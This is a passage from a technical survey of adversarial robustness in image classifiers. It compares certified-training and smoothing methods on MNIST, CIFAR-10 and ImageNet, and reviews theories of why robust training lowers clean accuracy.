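It is hard to find a small enough L. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid upper bound, but for 32 layers that each stretch distances by at most 1.5, that bound is about 430,000. The network's true constant may be far smaller, because the directions one layer stretches most are often not the ones the next layer stretches. Designers avoid this problem by building networks from layers whose constant is at most 1. Orthogonal matrices are a common choice because they rotate or reflect their input, which leaves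 all distances unchanged.

A Lipschitz constant of 1 guarantees very little if the margins are small, so training has to enlarge them, for example with a loss that stays positive until the correct class's score exceeds the next highest by √2·ε. The attention layers of transformers are a further problem because they multiply parts of the input by each other and so have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

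### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, runs the network on each, and returns the most common label. The certificate belongs to this vote, and the original network may still be vulnerable. If p_A is the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up, the label cannot change within the ℓ2 radius

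$$R \;=\; \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Moving the image by a distance r moves its noisy copies by r too. For Gaussian noise, this can lower Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most r/σ and raise Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most the same amount. Suppose σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. After a move of 0.3, p_A could be as low as 0.75 and p_B as high as 0.25. The two can become equal, at 0.5, only after a move of 0.64, so the certified radius is 0.64.

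Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the verifier estimates it from samples, and the estimate can be too high. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that smoothing methods usually keep the chance of a false certificate below 0.1%, which allows up to about ten false certificates in a test set of 10,000 images. Keeping the chance this low requires thousands to tens of thousands of network runs per image. More samples increase the radius only slowly. At a failure probability of 0.1%, 1,000 samples that all agree can certify a radius of 2.5σ, and 10,000 can certify 3.2σ.

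A larger radius therefore needs more noise, which makes the images harder to classify. Mao and colleagues quote CIFAR-10 results for Adaptive Randomized Smoothing, a variant that Lyu and colleagues published in 2024:

| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at ℓ∞ 2/255 | Certified at ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 79.21% | 48.79% | 0.00% |
| 0.50 | 65.47% | 51.98% | 8.96% |
| 1.00 | 49.96% | 40.71% | 14.07% |
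| 1.50 | 39.86% | 31.41% | 14.57% |

To cover every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255 in a CIFAR-10 image, ordinary smoothing would need an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. With σ = 0.12, that radius is 14.5σ, far more than 10,000 samples can certify. With σ = 1, the classifier only has to give the same label to about 96% of the noisy copies, but it then misclassifies half of the clean images. Smoothing is more competitive in the ℓ2 norm, where its formula gives a radius directly.

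### Training networks that a verifier can handle

IBP can also compute the bound that certified training minimises. When a layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix, the half-width of each output range is the sum of the input half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. Positive and negative weights cannot offset each other in this sum, so the ranges tend to grow from layer to layer. Training can keep them narrow by shrinking weights or switching neurons off.

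This penalises networks that have no errors to remove. In the example with three cases, y is always at least 1, but IBP training would respond to the bound of −1 and change the weights anyway. The loose bound thus works as strong regularisation, meaning that it restricts which functions the network can learn, and this lowers accuracy on unperturbed images too. Newer methods weaken the restriction by mixing the bound with an attack:

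- SABR runs PGD first and then applies IBP only to a small box around the point that PGD found. For MNIST at ε = 0.1, Mao and colleagues trained with a ball of radius 0.2 and a box of radius 0.08.
- TAPS applies IBP to the first layers and PGD to the rest. IBP overestimates the worst loss and PGD underestimates it, so the two errors partly cancel.
- MTL-IBP adds the two losses with a weight τ, as (1 − τ) times the PGD loss plus τ times the IBP loss.

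For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues tried τ from 0.01 to 0.05 at ε = 2/255 and from 0.4 to 0.6 at 8/255. A small weight on the bound is enough to make a network verifiable at the smaller radius, while the larger radius requires about half of the total weight.

To test the role of regularisation, Mao and colleagues took a linear approximation of each network and divided the width of the tightest possible range by the width of the IBP range. A ratio near 1 means that training has made IBP almost exact for the network. At the smaller radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, methods with lower ratios consistently had higher certified accuracy. At the larger radii, all the ratios were higher, and their relation to certified accuracy was unclear.

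Two results complicate this explanation. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, networks trained with TAPS and MTL-IBP had more inactive neurons than those trained with plain IBP but were still more accurate, so inactive neurons do not reliably indicate lost ability. Tighter bounds also do not always improve certified accuracy. CROWN-IBP, which replaces some of the interval steps with linear bounds, reached a certified accuracy of 32.59% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, against 35.28% for IBP. Mao and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes such results to tighter bounds making the training loss jump or change abruptly, which makes it harder to minimise.

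### Clean accuracy in a controlled comparison

Mao and colleagues benchmarked the methods by using each one to train the same seven-layer convolutional network, which has over 10 million parameters, and tuning each method's hyperparameters. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which contains 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes. The table shows the method with the highest certified accuracy in each setting, alongside ordinary and PGD training.

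| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Ordinary, clean | PGD, clean | PGD, under attack | Certified method | Clean | Certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50% | 99.47% | 98.97% | TAPS | 99.16% | 98.52% | 98.58% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50% | 99.43% | 93.83% | TAPS | 98.56% | 93.95% | 94.66% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 88.67% | 72.41% | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% |
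| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 78.71% | 35.93% | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 35.41% | 36.02% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 46.78% | 33.16% | MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 27.73% | 28.49% |

On MNIST, certified training lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, it lowered clean accuracy by 12.5 points at 2/255 and 37.0 points at 8/255, compared with 2.6 and 12.6 points for PGD training. The relative difference was largest on Tiny ImageNet, where PGD training reduced accuracy by 1.2 points and MTL-IBP reduced it by 12.0, a quarter of the ordinary network's accuracy.

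Despite this sacrifice, certified training appears to give less robustness than PGD training at the small radii on photographs. The PGD-trained network was 4.7 points more accurate under attack on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and the gap was about the same on Tiny ImageNet. The comparison is slightly uncertain because the MTL-IBP network's true worst-case accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images lies between 64.41% and 67.69%, and nobody has a useful lower limit for the PGD-trained network.

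At larger radii the difference shrinks or reverses. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the true worst-case accuracy is at most 35.93% for the PGD-trained network and at least 35.41% for the MTL-IBP network. PGD training can therefore lead by at most 0.52 points, but its clean accuracy is 24.4 points higher. On MNIST at 0.3, the certified accuracy of TAPS is higher than the upper limit for PGD training, which proves that the TAPS network is more robust on these test digits. Under attack, EDAC was more accurate than both, at 95.02%.

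None of six networks, each trained by a different certified method, gave a correct and certified answer at radius 0.3 for 452 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits. If the networks had failed independently, we would expect almost no such digits. Switching among these methods would therefore rarely help with a digit that one network cannot certify.

### Comparing whole trade-off curves

For each figure in the table, Mao and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest certified accuracy. A developer who cares more about clean accuracy could choose differently, for example by lowering τ. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare each method's Pareto front, which is the set of results where no other settings would raise either clean or certified accuracy without lowering the other.

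They tried 300 combinations of settings for each method on each benchmark. The search algorithm used earlier results to choose the next combination and measured certified accuracy with fast bounds. They ran complete verification only on the best candidates. The table compares one point from each front with the corresponding CTBENCH result on CIFAR-10, giving clean accuracy first and certified accuracy second.

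| Method | 2/255, CTBENCH | 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues | 8/255, CTBENCH | 8/255, Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |

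Differences below half a point mean little, since retraining the same configuration with another random seed can change the result by about that much. CROWN-IBP gained almost nine points of clean accuracy at 2/255, so poor settings caused much of its apparent weakness. At 8/255, plain IBP has the same certified accuracy as the newer methods, whose main advantage is a few more points of clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this radius has stalled.

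The fronts also show how much clean accuracy a developer can recover. Another SABR network at 2/255 reached 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, which is 1.8 points more clean accuracy and 0.3 points less certified accuracy than the SABR network in the table. Its clean accuracy is 9.3 points below that of ordinary training, so about three of the 12.5 points that MTL-IBP lost in CTBENCH were avoidable with almost no loss of certified accuracy. At 8/255, the highest clean accuracy in the table is still 35 points below that of ordinary training. On Tiny ImageNet, better settings raised MTL-IBP's clean accuracy from 35.97% to 39.75% and its certified accuracy from 27.73% to 30.67%.

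All these numbers are somewhat too high, because both groups chose their settings on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues call this problematic but did it to keep their results comparable with earlier work. When they chose settings on held-out training images instead, every front at 2/255 was worse. Part of that decline may come from having less training data, if the networks trained only on the remaining 80% of the images.

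The practice also widens the 1.4-point margin calculated earlier for MTL-IBP's certified accuracy of 64.41% in CTBENCH. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the CTBENCH search took up to 250 evaluations per benchmark. A margin that holds for 250 networks at once, with their settings fixed in advance, is 2.1 points.

### Larger networks and generated images

Hu and colleagues instead increased the size of Lipschitz networks. Earlier designs needed a lot of extra computation to keep their matrices orthogonal during training. Their design, LipNeXt, adjusts each matrix so that it stays very nearly orthogonal, and corrects the small remaining errors once per epoch. It also replaces convolutions, which combine neighbouring positions in an image, with shifts that preserve distances. These changes made it practical to train networks with up to two billion parameters.

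Some of the networks also trained on artificial pictures from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. These are the CIFAR-10 results, with certified accuracy at three ℓ2 radii:

| Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
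| 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without generated images, the larger network had higher clean accuracy but lower certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting on a small dataset. Results from the two networks with 256 million parameters support this explanation, since adding generated images raised certified accuracy at 108/255 by 11.6 points and clean accuracy by 3.2. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, which has many more training images than CIFAR-10, a sixteenfold increase in parameters improved both measures without generated images. Clean accuracy rose from 40.5% to 51.7%, and certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%.

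These radii are in the ℓ2 norm, so the figures cannot be ranked directly against those for IBP-based training. A limited comparison is still possible, because on CIFAR-10 an ℓ2 ball of radius 108/255 contains the whole ℓ∞ ball of radius 1.95/255. The largest network in the table therefore has a certified accuracy of at least 55.8% against ℓ∞ changes of almost 2/255, and a clean accuracy of 92.7%. MTL-IBP's certified accuracy was about nine points higher and its clean accuracy 14 points lower, with a far smaller network and no generated images. The 92.7% exceeds the 91.27% of the ordinary network in CTBENCH, but that network is also much smaller. Mądry and colleagues had already reached 95.2% with ordinary training in 2017.

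On the full ImageNet dataset, certified accuracy is much lower. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. BRONet, an earlier Lipschitz network with 86 million parameters, had reached 52.3% and 40.7% using generated images. A second two-billion-parameter LipNeXt was trained for a radius of 1, about seven times as large. Its clean accuracy was 16 points lower, at 41.0%, and its certified accuracy was 22.4%.

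## Theories of why robust training lowers clean accuracy

Loose bounds explain part of the loss of clean accuracy in certified training, but PGD training, which uses no bounds, also lowers clean accuracy on photographs. Researchers disagree about whether the images themselves, a shortage of training examples or the training method causes this loss.

### A conflict in the data

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that clean and robust accuracy can conflict no matter how much data a developer has. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

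- The strong feature x₁ equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.04. The strong feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time, and the sign of a single weak feature only 51.6% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has mean 0.04y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right more than 99.99% of the time. A classifier trained for clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

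An attacker who can change every feature by 0.08, or 2η, can move that average from 0.04y to −0.04y, and its sign is then almost always wrong. The same change hardly matters to x₁, which is either +1 or −1. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier has a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ, then against ℓ∞ attacks of radius 2η or more

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

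With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. The limit rises to 76% at 96% clean accuracy and to 95% at 95% clean accuracy. A classifier that uses only x₁ reaches this last limit.

The limit follows from the attacker's ability to imitate a rare kind of clean input. In 5% of clean inputs, x₁ is wrong and the weak features point the other way. A classifier with a clean error of 1% can follow x₁ in at most a fifth of these cases. In the other 95% of inputs, x₁ is right, but an attacker can reverse the weak features so that these inputs look exactly like the rare ones. The classifier now needs to follow x₁, and still does so at most a fifth of the time, which gives 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. (Making its errors on other clean inputs instead would gain it less.)

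More data cannot remove the tradeoff, since the argument applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution. Tsipras and colleagues show that in this setting an ordinary linear classifier has over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy, while an adversarially trained one has 95% on both.

Schmidt and colleagues' point about human vision also counts against this theory, since it suggests that an accurate and robust classifier exists. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because they ignore the brittle patterns that networks use. A network that matched ordinary clean accuracy on a particular dataset and was nearly as accurate under attack would refute the theory for that dataset, but failing to find one would be only weak evidence for it.

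### Non-robust features

The theory requires photographs to contain something like the weak features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested this directly. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big] > 0, \qquad\text{and robustly useful if}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0 .$$

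A non-robust feature is useful on clean inputs, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong label on average.

For their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a new class at random, and perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then replaced the label with the new class. To a person, the images looked barely altered and most of the labels were wrong. A new network trained on this set correctly classified 63.3% of the original test images, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training.

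Random labels might still leave a faint link between the visible object and its new label. Ilyas and colleagues therefore ran a stricter version in which the old label determined the new one, so every dog image, for example, might be labeled "cat". A network that relied on visible dog features would then give the wrong answer at test time. Accuracy was still 43.7%, so the network must have learned real information about the classes from the perturbations.

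They also made the reverse kind of dataset, whose images kept mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with good clean accuracy and considerable robustness.

These experiments are strong evidence that brittle features help classify real photographs and that ordinary networks use them. A robust network that cannot use them loses information, which may well lower its accuracy. But the experiments don't show that the remaining features are insufficient. Ilyas and colleagues point out that in some similar settings a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, although ordinary training finds an accurate but brittle one.

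### Clean error and boundary error

The inventors of TRADES describe the trade-off without saying which features cause it. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide robust error into two parts, as in the bound used earlier for unlabelled data, but here the parts add up exactly:

$$\text{robust error} \;=\; \text{clean error} \;+\; \Pr(\text{correct at the input, but within } \varepsilon \text{ of the decision boundary}).$$

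They call the last term the boundary error. In the ten-input example near the start, the clean error was 10% and the boundary error 30%.

This equation holds for every classifier, but it doesn't by itself imply that reducing one term increases the other. Zhang, Xing and colleagues give an example where that does happen. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, in strips of width ε that alternate between two classes. The perfect classifier has no clean error, but every input is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts the same class has a clean error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is also 50%. The example depends on perturbations that change the true label, and researchers try to choose a radius for images that rules these out.

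TRADES training puts a separate weight on each kind of error. In its loss,

$$\ell\big(f(x),\,y\big) \;+\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\, \ell\big(f(x),\,f(x')\big),$$

the first term penalises wrong answers on clean images. The other is the penalty described earlier, which ignores the true label and pushes the decision boundary away from the images. Zhang, Xing and colleagues varied the weight 1/λ for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 0.031, or about 8/255. The boundary error below is the difference between the two accuracies. Since it relies on PGD, it is a lower estimate.

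| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) | Clean error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 8.7% | 64.8% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% | 12.1% | 46.4% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 13.0% | 42.3% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 14.8% | 37.0% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 18.3% | 31.1% |

Increasing the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 18.2. Increasing it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised robust accuracy by only 6.0. On MNIST at radius 0.1, increasing the weight from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by a quarter of a point.

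The clean accuracy lost for a given gain in robust accuracy varies, even on CIFAR-10. When Yang and colleagues trained a different network with TRADES and raised the weight on its robustness term from 1 to 6, robust accuracy rose from 43.7% to 48.6% while clean accuracy fell only from 85.0% to 84.5%. A curve like the one in the table applies to a particular network and training procedure, and a better procedure may improve both accuracies.

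### The distance between classes

If the strips in the last example were more than 2ε apart, with no inputs in the gaps, the conflict would disappear. Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distances between differently labelled images to test whether image classes are separated in this way. Restricted ImageNet is a dataset made from some of the ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Radius ε | 2ε | Closest two training images | Closest test and training image |
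|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The distances exceed 2ε on every dataset, apart from a few duplicates and very noisy images. In SVHN, for instance, Yang and colleagues had to remove three of the 73,257 training examples, including a duplicated image with conflicting labels.

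They then prove that separated classes allow a perfect classifier. Suppose any two classes are at least 2r apart, and the classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class:

$$g(x) = \arg\min_i \; \mathrm{dist}\big(x,\ \text{class } i\big).$$

An image of a cat is at distance zero from the class of cats. If the classes are more than 2r apart and an attacker moves the image by less than r, it is still less than r from the class of cats and more than r from every other class, so the answer stays "cat". For the CIFAR-10 training images, r is 0.106, or 27 levels per pixel value, more than three times the usual radius. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in image classification is not intrinsic. They note that the classes in the model of Tsipras and colleagues are not separated, because normal distributions extend over the whole space and so overlap.

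However, separation in a finite sample is weak evidence against an inherent conflict, because a sample from the Tsipras model would also be separated. With the numbers used above, the closest pair with different labels among 60,000 inputs would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, or 25 times 2ε. The distance is this large because each pair differs in 10,000 noisy features and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest of those differences. Yet no classifier can be both 99% accurate and more than 19% robust on new inputs from this distribution.

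Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't prove anything about the full distribution. They still expect high accuracy and robustness to be possible on the test sets, because images of different classes evidently rarely lie close together there. Some function does classify those particular images robustly, but the proof defines it using the distance from an image to each complete class, which nobody knows. If a developer uses the distance to the training images instead, the function becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, and the theorem no longer guarantees that it classifies new images accurately. Li and colleagues' theorem also shows that separation between classes doesn't limit the size of the network required.

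Yang and colleagues attribute most of the drop in clean accuracy to poor generalization. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of clean test images, while an ordinary network reached 100% and 93.8%. Robust training therefore barely reduced clean accuracy on the training set, and nearly all of the loss appeared on new images.

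To reduce it, they added dropout, which switches off a random share of neurons at each training step. Each entry gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy under ten steps of PGD. "Mixed loss" is a weighted sum of clean and robust loss.

| Training | SVHN | SVHN with dropout | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.85 / 2.66 | 96.66 / 1.52 | 93.81 / 0.00 | 93.87 / 0.00 |
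| Adversarial | 91.68 / 54.17 | 93.05 / 57.90 | 83.51 / 43.51 | 85.20 / 43.07 |
| Mixed loss | 92.39 / 51.39 | 95.19 / 55.22 | 83.87 / 41.75 | 85.49 / 40.24 |
| TRADES, weight 3 | 91.85 / 54.37 | 94.10 / 62.41 | 85.55 / 46.63 | 86.43 / 49.01 |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 91.83 / 58.12 | 93.46 / 63.24 | 84.46 / 48.58 | 84.69 / 52.32 |

With dropout, every robust method improved on both measures on SVHN. The smallest gap in clean accuracy between a robust method and ordinary training fell from 3.5 points to 1.5, so at least part of the original loss was avoidable. On CIFAR-10, the smallest gap fell only from 8.3 points to 7.4, so most of the loss there remains unexplained.

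### Too few training examples

Poor generalization could also result from too little data, even if an accurate and robust rule exists. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which most inputs are whole numbers and the correct output equals the input, apart from some noise. A few inputs lie slightly to either side of a whole number and have the same correct output as that number. The true function is therefore a staircase with a flat step around every whole number, and it is both accurate and robust. The learner fits a smooth curve and prefers curves that bend less.

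A small training set contains almost only whole numbers, and ordinary training fits a straight line through them. The line is right at every whole number, including those missing from the training set, and slightly wrong at the rare inputs in between. Robust training also requires the curve to be flat around each training example. Suppose the training set contains 0 and 4 but not the numbers between them. The smoothest curve that is flat at both ends has an S shape, and it gives 0.625 at 1 and 3.375 at 3 instead of the correct values, 1 and 3.

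Once the training set includes every whole number, robust training recovers the staircase and becomes more accurate than ordinary training, because it also handles the rare inputs correctly. If all the steps have the same height, so that the true function is a flat line, robust training helps at every sample size. Robust training lowers clean accuracy when the robust rule is more complicated than one that is nearly as accurate on clean inputs. Optimisation difficulties do not cause this drop, since the training problem is convex and the algorithm can find its exact solution.

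*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020), by the same group, shows that extra correct data can increase the error in linear regression even without noise. Suppose the true output is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃ with θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0, and the only training input is (0, 0, 1). A learner that chooses the smallest weights that fit the data gets θ₃ right and sets the other two weights to zero. If the input (1, 1, 0) is added with its correct output, 1, the first two weights must sum to 1, and the smallest that fit are ½ and ½. This halves the error in θ₁ but creates an error in θ₂, which was right before.

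Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much each coordinate varies in new inputs. If the average of x₁² is 1 and that of x₂² is 10, and the coordinates are uncorrelated, the average squared error rises from 1 to (1 + 10)/4 = 2.75. If both averages are 1, it falls to 0.5. The general theorem identifies three cases in which extra data never increases the clean error:

- All coordinates vary equally and independently.
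- The training data, including the extra points, determine every weight.
- The only extra point lies along one of the principal directions in which inputs vary.

This also suggests a remedy. Among all weights that fit both examples, the learner can choose those whose predictions on typical inputs stay closest to the ordinary model's. In this example, those weights are θ₁ = 10/11 and θ₂ = 1/11, and the error drops to 0.09. Robust self-training applies this idea by training an ordinary model, using it to label additional inputs, and then training robustly on all the data. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that for noiseless linear regression, the resulting model's clean error never exceeds the ordinary model's, and its robust error equals its clean error. The proof assumes unlimited unlabelled data and doesn't extend to neural networks.

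The staircase example shows that robust training can lower clean accuracy without any conflict in the data, but it doesn't prove that this explains the loss on photographs. If the clean accuracy gap stopped shrinking as labelled data increased, that would be evidence against this explanation.

Raghunathan and colleagues also reject a rival explanation, which they attribute to Nakkiran (2019), that networks are too simple to represent a rule that is both accurate and robust. They note that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reached 100% robust accuracy on its training images. This does not rule out the explanation, because by the theorem of Li and colleagues, robust accuracy on new data may require a far larger network than robust accuracy on the training images.

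### Ambiguous labels

Some pictures have no single correct label. A blurred animal might be a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3, so even the best possible classifier is wrong 30% of the time. The average of such unavoidable errors over all inputs is the Bayes error. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) proves that robust classification has a larger unavoidable error and shows how to calculate it from the data distribution and the size of the ball.

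Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Those below 0.4 always belong to class A, and those above 0.6 always belong to class B. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the probability of B rises steadily from 0 to 1. The best threshold is 0.5, with a Bayes error of 5%. At a radius of 0.1, the ball around every input between 0.4 and 0.6 crosses that threshold, so the robust error is 20%, and no other rule has a lower robust error.

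But the same threshold also gives the best clean accuracy, so in this example ambiguity and closeness limit robust accuracy without lowering clean accuracy. Clean accuracy falls only when the most robust rule differs from the most accurate one, as with the alternating strips. Bayes error therefore explains an upper limit on certified and robust accuracy better than it explains the loss of accuracy on clean images.

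A weaker requirement raises this ceiling. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) considers classifiers that must classify most points in the ball correctly, rather than all of them. It proves that their unavoidable error is at least as large as that of fully robust classifiers over a much smaller ball.

Most standard datasets give each image a single definite label, so it is hard to tell how much ambiguity they contain. Yang and colleagues cite earlier calculations in which the unavoidable robust error on standard datasets was zero at the usual radii. This is expected if a calculation uses only the recorded images and labels, because images with different labels are almost never within 2ε of each other. To find more ambiguity, a researcher has to estimate how label probabilities change between images, and the result depends on that estimate.

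### Images near the decision boundary

A recent theory is that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because of how it treats the most difficult images. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the usual radius of 8/255. They identified the training images that the network classified correctly but that an attack could cause it to misclassify within 0.8/255, a tenth of that radius. Reducing or removing the perturbations on these boundary images during training hardly affected the network's final robustness, and a suitable small perturbation improved its clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbations on the other images made the network much less robust.

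If this result holds more widely, full-size perturbations of boundary images lower clean accuracy with almost no benefit. Some earlier researchers gave these images more weight in training because they seemed the most important, while others reduced their weight or perturbed them less.

Wang and colleagues attribute the cost to a misalignment between inputs and the network's internal layers. They propose that as an image x moves towards its perturbed version x + Δ, the output h of every layer should change in proportion:

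$$h(x+\mu\Delta) - h(x) \;=\; \mu\,\big(h(x+\Delta)-h(x)\big) \qquad \text{for } 0\le\mu\le 1 .$$

The network should register the perturbation gradually, as long as its final label stays the same. The proposed training method uses smaller perturbations for images near the decision boundary and adds a penalty for inconsistent predictions on two altered versions of an image. It reportedly improves the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

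The experiment on boundary images supports the method better than it supports the explanation, because it varied the size of the perturbations but not the alignment of the layers. The staircase suggests a simpler explanation, that forcing the function to be flat around awkward examples bends it elsewhere. Alignment alone cannot be enough for robustness, because a linear network satisfies the equation exactly, and Goodfellow and colleagues showed how vulnerable linear models are. Wang and colleagues present the equation as a guiding idea, not as a training objective.

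They also prove that, in the two-cloud model of Schmidt and colleagues, the gap between the lower bounds on clean and robust error grows with the dimension d, and that on the order of √d unlabelled examples can close it. Like the results on self-training, this result concerns the amount of data and does not involve alignment between layers.

### What the theories predict for more data and larger networks

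The theories differ most clearly in their predictions for the clean accuracy gap between ordinary and robust training when the radius stays fixed. The predictions for more data assume that the extra examples come from the same distribution.

| Explanation | More training data | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent conflict | The gap levels off above zero (about 5 points in the example with p = 0.95) | The gap remains |
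| Too few examples | The gap closes, and robust training may end up more accurate | No definite prediction |
| Network too small | The gap remains | The gap shrinks |
| Ambiguous labels | The ceiling on robust accuracy remains, with or without a clean accuracy gap | The ceiling remains |
| Misaligned layers | In the two-cloud model, unlabelled data is enough to close the gap | No definite prediction |

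The TRADES decomposition is missing from the table because it holds at every data and network size and predicts no particular gap.

Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when examples were few and reduced it only on larger training sets, whereas Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between standard and robust training on CIFAR-10 shrank as they added data. A theory by Min and others (2020), which Raghunathan and colleagues summarise, allows for both results. Under this theory, the gap widens and then closes as data increases if perturbations are too small to change the true label, but never closes if they are large enough to change it. A gap that widens on a limited dataset therefore doesn't establish an inherent conflict between robustness and accuracy, because it might close with more data.

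## Experiments on the clean accuracy of adversarially trained models

To test the theories about lost clean accuracy, researchers train the same network design on the same images with and without adversarial examples, then vary one factor, such as the perturbation radius or the number of images. They use one design so that differences between designs don't affect the comparison. The earliest comparison of this kind found no loss of clean accuracy.

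### A small gain on MNIST

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on every MNIST digit and on a copy perturbed by a single signed step of 0.25, with equal weight on the two. The error fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, a difference of ten digits out of 10,000, which could easily be chance. A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, gives better evidence. It overfitted slightly with ordinary training and had an error of 1.14%, while five runs with adversarial training averaged 0.782%, or about 36 fewer mistakes. Part of this gain may come from stopping at a better time, because Goodfellow and colleagues chose the length of adversarial training by the error on attacked validation digits.

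They explained the gain as regularisation and worked out the details for logistic regression, a linear model for two classes labelled +1 and −1. Since an attack lowers a linear model's score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, adversarial training minimises

$$\log\Big(1+\exp\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y\,(w\cdot x+b)\big)\Big).$$

If ε‖w‖₁ = 2, the attack raises the loss from 0.31 to 1.31 on an input that the model classifies with a narrow margin, y(w·x + b) = 1. With a margin of 10, the loss stays below 0.001 even under attack. Adversarial training therefore pushes the weights towards zero less strongly as the model becomes more confident, whereas an ordinary penalty on ‖w‖₁ does not weaken. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied such a penalty to the first layer of their MNIST network, the training error stayed above 5% even with a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth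 of their ε.

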